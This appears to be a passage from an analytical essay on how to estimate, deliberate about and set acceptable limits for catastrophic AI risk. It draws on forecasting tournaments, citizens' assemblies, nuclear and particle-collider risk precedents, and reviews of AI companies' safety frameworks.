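### Grading an estimate

Funtowicz and Ravetz devised a notation, NUSAP, that records such weaknesses next to the number. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are common in laboratory reports. The assessment is an overall judgement of how far to trust the figure, and the pedigree describes how people produced it and what supports it. Carlsmith's estimate might look like this in NUSAP.

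| Part | Entry for Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Numeral | About 5% (the inputs don't justify 5.1%) |
| Unit | One person's credence that AI systems seeking power will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 |
| Spread | About 1% to 40% on Carlsmith's own low and high inputs |
| Assessment | A rough guide to the order of magnitude; Carlsmith later doubled it |
| Pedigree | Weak |

Assessors often score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. A comparison with the chance of a large asteroid impact makes the scores easier to interpret.

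| Criterion | Asteroid impact | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 3: thousands of smaller impacts | 1: experience with less capable AI |
| Theory | 4: well-tested physics | 1: disputed accounts of how advanced AI would behave |
| Method | 4: standard calculations | 2: clear steps, but judgement supplies the numbers |
| Checks | 2: observers can check the rate of small impacts | 0: nobody can check the total |
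| **Total out of 16** | **13** | **4** |

Another assessor might change any of these scores by a point, but the gap would remain. Given its low pedigree score, the 5% figure could be too low as easily as too high.

Sensitivity auditing examines a model's purpose and framing as well as its numbers. An auditor looks for hidden assumptions, asks whether the modeller has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and checks whether the mathematics is mainly there to impress. Carlsmith does fairly well here because he published his reasoning, tried other inputs and warned readers about the precision of his numbers. An auditor also asks whether the model provides the information the decision requires, and his estimate does badly on this test. A company deciding whether to delay a release needs to know how much the delay would change the risk, but Carlsmith's 5% is only an estimate of the total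 risk.

Another comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why the change is hard to estimate. Asteroids are dangerous whether or not people do anything, so an analyst can start from a world without precautions. AI is dangerous only if people build it, and companies work on controlling it anyway because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious baseline for measuring what a safety policy adds.

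Asking forecasters for two probabilities of catastrophe, one with a policy and one without, doesn't fully isolate the policy's effect. They might give a higher probability if governments pause AI development, simply because governments are more likely to pause after something frightening has happened. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one decision changed. AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but they did worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. They have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

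### What a rough number can support

A weak estimate can still be good enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety over ten years would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by about 1 in 65,000. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk of extinction comes to about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly over the rest of the century, and the spending would have to remove about 3% of that risk. On the AI experts' median of 3%, it would have to remove only about 0.4% of the risk. Someone still has to judge how much the spending can achieve, but a government doesn't need to decide which group is right about extinction.

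The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned in a similar way. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a lesser catastrophe by 2100, one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. They may have thought AI safety was short of money.

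Narayanan and Kapoor could accept some of this spending, because they favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. Their warning applies more strongly to decisions that impose large burdens and depend on where the true risk falls within that range. In the release example, the break-even chance of 1 in 1,800 fell between the experts' estimates, so the company had to choose whom to believe or look for a safer option. Jones's simplest growth model requires even more precision. Under that model, society should keep using AI if the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and stop at once if it is 2%, but no existing method can distinguish between those two levels of risk.

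## What citizens do when asked to deliberate about AI

Since 2023, companies, universities and governments have asked more than 4,000 people to deliberate about AI, mostly about its everyday uses. A fair test of a citizens' assembly is whether lay people can follow the arguments, change their minds for good reasons and reach conclusions that last. It would be unreasonable to expect an accurate estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because experts' own estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

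| Exercise | Sponsor | Participants | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Online votes on short statements | Principles for an AI model |
| Community Forum, 2023 | Meta | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Online video groups of ten | How chatbots should behave |
| Community Forum, 2024 | Meta | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Separate discussions in each country | Personalised AI agents |
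| National deliberation, October 2025 | Stanford University | 202 people across the US and 52 from Colorado | Deliberative Poll | Colorado's law on automated decisions |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | Four days in person | AI in general |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft | 503 people in the US and India | Online groups | AI agents |
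| Snohomish County assembly, spring 2026 | Five foundations | 29 residents, from 40 selected | Three weekends in person | The county's own use of AI |
| South Korean panel, September 2026 | A presidential committee | 200 people aged 15 or over | Ten days' study, then two days together | Jobs, income and public services |

### Chatbots, public services and jobs

Anthropic's exercise was more like an elaborate poll than an assembly. The participants voted on statements about how an AI model should behave and could add their own, but they didn't meet or question experts. They cast about 38,000 votes, and roughly half the ideas in the resulting constitution matched Anthropic's own. The company did not keep the public involved afterwards. As Landemore points out, a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts.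 In 2025 the company did use an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes for AI, but the users never heard one another's reasons.

Meta's forums use Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin runs from Stanford. The organisers survey a representative sample, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues and question competing experts, and then survey them again. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the 2023 forum had a control group in each country, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from other changes in opinion. Participants considered questions such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with one. They left with a more positive view of AI, especially if they had known little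 about it.

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes broad support for personalised AI in the five countries it covered. However, Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted control and disliked agents that completed tasks without their knowledge. The American and Indian participants in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but would accept it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. This answer is useful to designers and regulators because it includes the condition for acceptance.

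Meta promises periodic updates on how each forum affects its decisions. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that companies running such forums still set the agenda, often leave out key questions, and treat the results as advice. Governments can also choose narrow questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* was about a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home. The law doesn't cover generative AI.

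Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held its assembly after journalists revealed that local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer emails from residents and draft policy. Civic Genius, the non-profit organiser, posted 15,000 invitations and selected 40 people, most of whom took part, according to Barrett and Greene. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), 29 people met and each received $500. The question, according to Civic Genius' *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, was how the county should use AI to make services "more effective and efficient". This wording seems to assume that the county should use AI, although some members arrived wanting it to use none.

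The members heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, and acted out scenes such as a heart-attack victim calling an AI operator that was slow to understand. One group proposed that the county should stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit nearer 5%. So people with no technical training can at least debate a numerical safety threshold, though an error rate in an office system is much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe.

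Each recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did. The assembly wanted humans to make all final decisions and staff to disclose when AI had helped to answer an email. It also proposed an oversight board that would classify each AI system by risk. The members presented their report to the county council on 8 July. The council recognized their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but this doesn't commit it to adopting any of the recommendations. Before the assembly met, HeraldNet's editorial *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* said that the council was expected to hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would accept or reject.

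The South Korean panel has a clearer route into policy. The organisers recruited its members by dialling random telephone numbers, and reserved half the places for people aged 15 to 34 because they will live longest with the effects of AI. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) says 20 panel members would then work with 20 experts to turn the panel's conclusions into policy proposals by November. The committee planned to discuss these with ministries. But it limited the agenda to social and economic questions about AI, such as how to secure people's incomes.

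### Almost no one has deliberated about catastrophe

DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. None with randomly selected members appears to have made human extinction or loss of control to AI its main question. Landemore and Tang have proposed a global assembly on the pace of AI, but it has not yet been held.

The Swiss assembly came closest among the exercises in the table, because its members could choose their own issues. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers surveyed 734 people, 63% of whom were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. They chose 40 members from the respondents who were willing to attend. After two days of talks and discussion, the members had identified eight groups of issues, which they later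 reduced to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of AI output, and responsible use. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office and a tax on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses.

Loss of control was not among the five issues, though the members wrote in their preamble that AI was a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself. Perhaps they thought other problems were more pressing, or that Switzerland could do little about this one. They may also have chosen issues for which they could write a practical proposal in a day. Whatever the reason, a worry that most people express in a survey can nearly disappear when a group has to agree on priorities.

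Project Save the World, a peace group, held a five-week "AI Risk Inquiry" beginning in October 2025. The participants were members of the group who had signed up, according to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their first recommendation, in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), was about the energy and water that data centres use.

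### An evening at Harvard

The most direct evidence of how people revise their views on extinction comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which reports surveys of the audience before and after a public lecture in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. One counterargument was that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

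About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad bands and the median moved up by one. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

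| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as a sign that people had gained clarity, but a persuasive speaker could have the same effect. Before the event, people's estimates had no significant relation to their familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates. The survey can't show whether the newcomers were catching up with arguments that others had already taken into account or were too easily persuaded.

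The study has other limits, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. People who choose to attend a lecture with such a title are not typical, and only two of the self-described experts changed their answers. The audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. There was no control group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Still, the study shows that newcomers can change their views on extinction in an evening, whereas the forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament barely changed theirs in four months.

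### Does the public think the risk is 1%, 15% or 26%?

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It adjusted the answers to represent the population and estimated that the most common answer was about 1%, the median 15% and the mean 26%. It also estimated that about 13% of people would say exactly zero. The mean is high because some people gave very large probabilities. From the same survey, a company could accurately report that the most common answer was 1%, and a campaigner that half of Americans put the risk at 15% or more.

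The public's median was five times the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament and about 40 times the superforecasters'. But the public's answers probably don't reflect settled beliefs. In an earlier survey that offered verbal choices instead of percentages, Rethink Priorities estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". General worry about AI hardly changed between the group's April and June surveys, so the way the questions were asked probably explains much of the difference.

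In the June survey, an estimated 68% of people worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. Half put the risk at 15% or more, so at least 18% must have given a risk that high while worrying little or not at all. These answers can be consistent, because people can avoid dwelling on a danger they can't control. But they suggest that a modeller shouldn't assume people would act on the 15% estimate.

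Members of an assembly would therefore arrive with very different estimates, many of them tentative. If the organisers averaged these, a few very high estimates would strongly affect the result. It would be more useful to show the whole spread, ask people for their reasons, and see which estimates they still hold after the discussion.

### Do the organisers determine the result?

People viewed AI more favourably after the Swiss assembly and after Meta's 2023 forum. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, in which people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of them. At Harvard, where the main speaker argued that AI could kill everyone, the audience became more worried. These results don't conflict, because someone could reasonably like chatbots more and fear superintelligence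 more. But in each case opinion moved as one might expect from the material, which gives whoever chooses the material a good deal of power.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed in discussion predicted how the group's opinions would shift, and predicted it more strongly when they justified their statements well. Making novel arguments didn't strengthen the prediction. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that participants respond to reasons and don't simply follow whatever they hear. But a well-justified argument can still be wrong, and participants can't weigh arguments that nobody presents.

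Participants are also poorly placed to notice what their briefings leave out. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, gave the Swiss assembly its introductory talk on AI and was among the experts who spoke the next day. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Because they had just learned the subject from him, the high rating is weak evidence that he was fair, though he may well have been. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* raises the related question of whether citizen juries' conclusions about AI can reshape the technology or only reaffirm it.

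The Snohomish members did challenge their organisers. Several asked why they couldn't hear from the county staff whose work they were writing rules for. The county's executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist, complained to KNKX that the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations outside the sessions, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

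Organisers can ask outsiders to check the briefing materials, as the Stanford lab did for the 2025 industry forum. Running several panels at once with different experts would be a stronger safeguard. The waste-plant trial in the Black Forest used ten panels. If ten panels on AI catastrophe heard different speakers and still made similar recommendations, the choice of speakers would matter much less.

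### Do the opinions last, and can 29 people represent a county?

Kestin and Soares surveyed people at the end of the evening, and the Swiss organisers used an exit survey, so neither result shows what people thought a month later. The best evidence on lasting effects comes from other subjects. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a weekend to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care. About a year later, the participants still differed from a control group in how they voted. The researchers attributed this to greater political engagement, so it doesn't show that participants kept the opinions they had formed that weekend. An opinion on AI might also change for a good reason, since the technology could be very different a year later.

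A high voting threshold partly makes up for a small sample. Suppose the 29 Snohomish members were a random sample of residents and voted independently. A proposal that only half the county would support after the same process would then have about a 1-in-3,700 chance of reaching 80%, while one that 80% would support would fail more than half the time. So most residents would probably support the 35 successful recommendations after the same process, but a narrow failure is only weak evidence that a proposal lacks broad support. For example, a recommendation that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments or types of job got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of passing.

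Most people decline an invitation to join an assembly, so its members are not really a random sample. EPFL wrote to 7,000 people, and only 177 were willing and available for all four days. People who had been to university made up 44% of survey respondents and 49% of volunteers, while people who placed themselves on the right made up 11% and 7%. The organisers corrected some of this when they drew the final 40, but they could balance only the traits they had measured. Discussion also makes members' votes less independent. If one speaker misleads an assembly about whether AI systems would resist shutdown, making the assembly larger won't correct the mistake.

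### Would a panel of experts do better?

Experts are sensitive to wording too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, while the mean was 16.2%, a skew like that in the public's answers. When the question specified human failure to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

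Selection matters just as much for expert panels, and many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had links to effective altruism. Their opinions were more stable than those of the Harvard newcomers, but opinions can be stable because people have weighed the evidence or because they have stopped considering new arguments.

Experts have an advantage on technical questions. Most citizens would probably have missed the falsified probabilities that a specialist spotted in SaferAI's model of a cyberattack, and AI experts have forecast AI progress better than the general public. There is no comparable evidence that experts estimate the chance of extinction better. To compare the two groups directly, researchers could give a panel of experts and a panel of randomly chosen citizens the same evidence and speakers, change the wording of the questions for half of each panel, and survey everyone again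 six months later.

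## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose experts and citizens agreed that AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next hundred years. A company could still consider that risk acceptable in return for cures and wealth, while one of its neighbours could consider it outrageous, without either disputing the figure. To settle the disagreement, they would need a risk acceptance criterion, a stated level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead, and they would have to agree on who may set it.

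How much risk is acceptable depends largely on who bears it. A climber may take risks with her own life that she shouldn't impose on a stranger. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed limiting the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

### What the nuclear limits measure

The British nuclear regulator uses a similar scale. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

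The regulator's targets are for individual risk, the chance that an accident at the site kills a particular person. Ziosi and colleagues give these figures "per plant-year", which a reader might take for the chance that a plant kills anybody. If 50 neighbours each faced the highest tolerable risk, accidents there would kill one of them every 200 years on average.

A 1% chance of AI catastrophe over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, right at the upper limit for tolerable risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was 3% by 2100, or about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is unacceptable on this scale. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is tolerable only if developers have done everything practicable to reduce the risk. The risk would be broadly acceptable only if it were below about 1 in 10,000 for the whole century.

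This comparison makes the risk from AI look more acceptable than it should, because a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people would die together. If everyone alive faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, about 800,000 deaths would be expected a year. The nuclear regulator has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more, with a stricter upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year. A 1% risk over a century is ten times that level, and the target wasn't designed for accidents that kill everyone.

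### What if everyone could die at once?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent tried to work out a stricter limit for this case. He started from British rules on nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk until it is below 1 in a million a year for the most exposed group. An accident covered by these rules would typically kill fewer than ten people. If society accepts at most a 1-in-a-million risk of killing about five people, and killing six billion is at least a billion times worse, the limit for killing everyone should be below about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Kent then added 10¹⁷ future lives, which tightened the limit by another factor of ten million.

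Some physicists and officials preferred an "asteroid test", under which a human-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. That natural risk was then estimated at about 1 in a billion a year.

| Possible limit | Highest acceptable risk per year | How far a 1% risk over a century exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, upper limit for one person | 1 in 10,000 | Roughly equal |
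| Nuclear, broadly acceptable for one person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 times |
| Asteroid test | 1 in 1 billion | 100,000 times |
| Kent, counting people now alive | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 100 billion times |
| Kent, counting future lives too | 1 in 10²² | 10¹⁸ times |

The strictest of these limits is 10¹⁸ times lower than the loosest, a far wider gap than that between the experts' estimates of the risk. Kent's figures follow from his premises, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that a new technology met them. Applying them to AI would amount to a ban. The asteroid test is more practical, but its rationale is weak. As Kent points out, an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent couldn't excuse itself by saying that far more people die naturally.

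### The burden of proof at the colliders

Kent was writing about a dispute over Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, which in 1999 was preparing to smash heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might create "killer strangelets", a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Four physicists who reviewed the danger for the laboratory thought theory ruled it out. They also used the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Moon to calculate upper bounds on the risk.

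One of these bounds was about 1 in 10,000 over the machine's ten-year life, and the physicists said it left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and said they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the American government had already approved the experiment, partly on the basis of the first version.

Another group calculated a bound of 1 in 50 million. For a population of six billion, that still allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone was not reassuring enough. The leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. (Both figures were ceilings, and the true risk may well have been zero.)

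CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, faced a similar dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, which some critics thought might create a black hole that would slowly consume the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how CERN's argument changed. In 2003 its reviewers relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate. After a prominent physicist questioned that theory, a second review in 2008 relied instead on cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years. The most careful version of this argument depended on the survival of eight white dwarfs, stars dense enough to have trapped any black holes the rays produced. All five members of the 2008 review group were physicists from CERN's own theory division.

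Opponents tried to stop the collider in court. In the United States, they could seek a temporary halt by arguing that the harm from going ahead would far outweigh the harm from waiting, and that they had raised "serious questions" about safety. The first argument was easy to make. A judge could hardly assess the second, because few people outside particle physics could follow the calculations and every expert had a stake in the answer. An American court dismissed one suit for lack of jurisdiction, and no court had ruled on the merits when Johnson wrote.

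So in practice the burden of proof fell on the objectors. CERN never had to show that the risk was below a limit somebody else had set in advance. The collider has since run for years without harm, as nearly all physicists expected. But because the laboratory reviewed itself and the critics couldn't get a hearing, the process would have gone just as smoothly if the physicists had been wrong.

Kent wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested hiring two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and a "red team" to try to prove the experiment dangerous. The judge Richard Posner later took up the idea, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008).

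Price and Connelly (2023) apply a similar principle to AI in *Nature and the Machines*. They argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They criticise the journal *Nature* for dismissing existential risk from AI without showing that it is improbable enough to ignore. They suggest the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. But it isn't clear what corresponds to a flight in AI. If it is a year of development, the limit is 1 in 10 million a year. If it is the release of a model, and companies release 50 a year, the limit is 1 in 200,000 a year.

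The burden of proof is also harder for AI developers to meet than it was for CERN, because they have no equivalent of the well-tested theory or the billions of years of natural collisions that CERN's physicists could cite.

### How AI companies set their limits

In American aviation, the regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. AI companies mostly decide for themselves, and they rarely state a probability. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model triggers extra safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is an AI that can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. This threshold is specific, but it doesn't establish how likely a disaster would be with the safeguards in place.

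*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for acceptance criteria in the published frameworks of twelve companies. None combined a severity of harm with a probability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Google DeepMind says it has no explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk most closely tied to loss of control.

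Several companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. The baseline is often the risk from models that rivals have already released. Under the 2025 policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

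This makes some sense, because a company that holds back a model when a similarly dangerous one is already on the market loses business and protects hardly anyone. But the baseline can rise with each release. If each new model may be up to 20% riskier than the riskiest one already available, twelve releases can make the risk almost nine times as high, even though every company has kept to the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. A limit on marginal risk therefore can't replace a limit on total risk.

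Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The right-hand column shows how well each company sets limits on risk and measures itself against them.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
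| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

No company documented how it had arrived at its tolerance for risk. Almost all scored zero on whether they had sought outside guidance or public input about it. Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on research and industry forums, neither of which is public input. Meta and Anthropic have asked thousands of people how a chatbot should behave, but nothing in their frameworks suggests that they asked anyone outside the company how much risk of catastrophe to run. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Under the policy reviewed, Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy made that decision.

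The low totals need careful interpretation because the benchmark is deliberately demanding. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every point would still score only 54%. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework. They also judged documents, not conduct, so a company may do more or less than it has written down. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It explained the change at length, but it was still revising its own limit.

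### What the public has said

Researchers have begun to propose ways to involve the public. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Choi and Rogers (2025) want public input to inform the thresholds, and Schuett and colleagues (2025) suggest panels of stakeholders. The choice of participants could change the result considerably, because companies would presumably have seats on a stakeholder panel, whereas a group chosen by lot would include hardly anyone who profits from a release. Either group would need to decide how bad an outcome the limit covers, what yearly chance of it is tolerable, and whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. If it applied only to each model, the total risk could still rise with every release.

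Altman's view that people should accept "some bad things happening" is also a sort of acceptance criterion, but it leaves all of these questions open. On its own, the phrase could cover anything from more online fraud to mass death. Most people would probably accept more fraud in return for enough benefits, but that doesn't commit them to accepting mass death.

Polls suggest that Americans want more caution than they are getting. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological lead, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In a survey the same year for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. These similar results are more convincing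 because the sponsors have such different aims. The 2026 polls that Austin and Hendrix cite also suggest that Americans want more caution.

But none of these results gives a number for acceptable risk. "Proven safe" can't mean zero risk, since no aircraft or reactor would meet that standard, and people who want slower progress may be thinking of jobs or privacy rather than extinction. The polls are a good reason to doubt that the public has accepted the companies' current limits, but they help very little in choosing better ones.

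### The benefits a limit gives up

An expected-value modeller would object to any fixed limit on risk, because it leaves out the benefits of going ahead. If AI carried a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of killing everyone, preventing about 1.3% of the world's yearly deaths would be enough for it to save more of the people now alive, in expectation, than it killed. In Jones's simplest growth model, society should at first accept a yearly extinction risk of 1%, a hundred times the nuclear regulator's upper limit for one person. A fixed limit also can't guide a choice when every option exceeds it. The race-focused expert in the earlier example put the chance of catastrophe at 0.3% if the company released its model and 0.9% if it waited, so a limit of 0.1% would forbid both.

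Kent calls this objection partially fair. He grants that physics experiments may lead to discoveries that save many lives, so his own limits may be too strict. But he points out that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and that anyone who relies on them should say so openly. Brookhaven's defenders had told the public that the experiment was safe, which is different from saying that its benefits justified the risk.

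The calculation of lives saved also leaves out who gains and who loses. A patient may gladly take a 1-in-10,000 risk for a cure, but a healthy person in a country with little access to AI would bear the same risk for much less benefit.

British nuclear regulation already uses both ideas. Above the upper limit, an operator can't normally justify the risk by pointing to cheap electricity. Below it, the operator may stop adding safeguards once their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. Something similar could work for AI, with a limit on the total risk and expected-value reasoning below it. But a nuclear operator has to persuade a regulator that can shut the plant, while an AI company mostly sets the limit, weighs the benefits and approves the result itself.

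## Can a deliberating public speak for future generations?

A limit on the risk of catastrophe also matters to people not yet born, who cannot object to it. Many democratic theorists hold that a political decision should take account of everyone whose interests it significantly affects, and some add that all of them have a right to take part. An assembly can try to meet this standard for living people by drawing members by lottery from every region and age group, but it cannot include future people.

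Unlike living people who miss a meeting, future people cannot choose a representative, explain what they need, complain when the representative gets it wrong, or vote for somebody else. *The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä, 2024) distinguishes two failures that result. Misrepresentation happens when someone claims to speak for future people but misjudges or distorts their interests, like a dictator who wants to restore an empire for posterity. Negligence happens when policymakers overlook those interests or knowingly ignore them, as a parliament might if it knows that a pension scheme will run out of money and does nothing.

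*Representing Future Generations* (Thompson 2010) argues that we can't rely on each generation of parents to protect its children's interests, because the link between generations weakens with distance and many policies now have their largest effects a century or more ahead. Relying on parents works better for catastrophes that would also kill people alive today. Voters already know that extinction is bad, but they might need an advocate for future generations when they decide how much to give up to make it less likely.

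### People who owe their existence to the decision

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out another difficulty, the non-identity problem. Suppose a government must choose between a cheap energy policy that leaves dangerous pollution for centuries and a cleaner, more expensive one. Under each policy people take different jobs, move to different towns and meet different partners, so after several generations the two policies lead to different populations. A woman born in 2200 under the cheap policy breathes polluted air, but under the clean policy she would never have existed. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the cheap policy made her worse off.

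As Thompson notes, political representation normally assumes identifiable constituents whose interests the representative serves. This assumption is awkward for anyone who wants to represent future people. If a representative votes for clean energy, different people will be born, so her vote doesn't improve the lives of those who would have lived with the pollution.

Most philosophers think this problem can be solved, according to Philosophy News' *Democracy and Future Generations*. One suggestion is to give rights to future people as a type, meaning whoever turns out to exist, rather than to particular individuals. A building code works somewhat like this, because it protects whoever lives in the house.

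But the suggestion doesn't cover extinction. If only people who will exist have rights, extinction violates no future person's rights, because there would be no future people. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this problem by appealing to the value of future lives, and Thompson similarly suggests representing something like future human flourishing. That covers extinction, but the representative then speaks for a value that living people already disagree about, rather than for a group of people.

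### Representing them or only considering them

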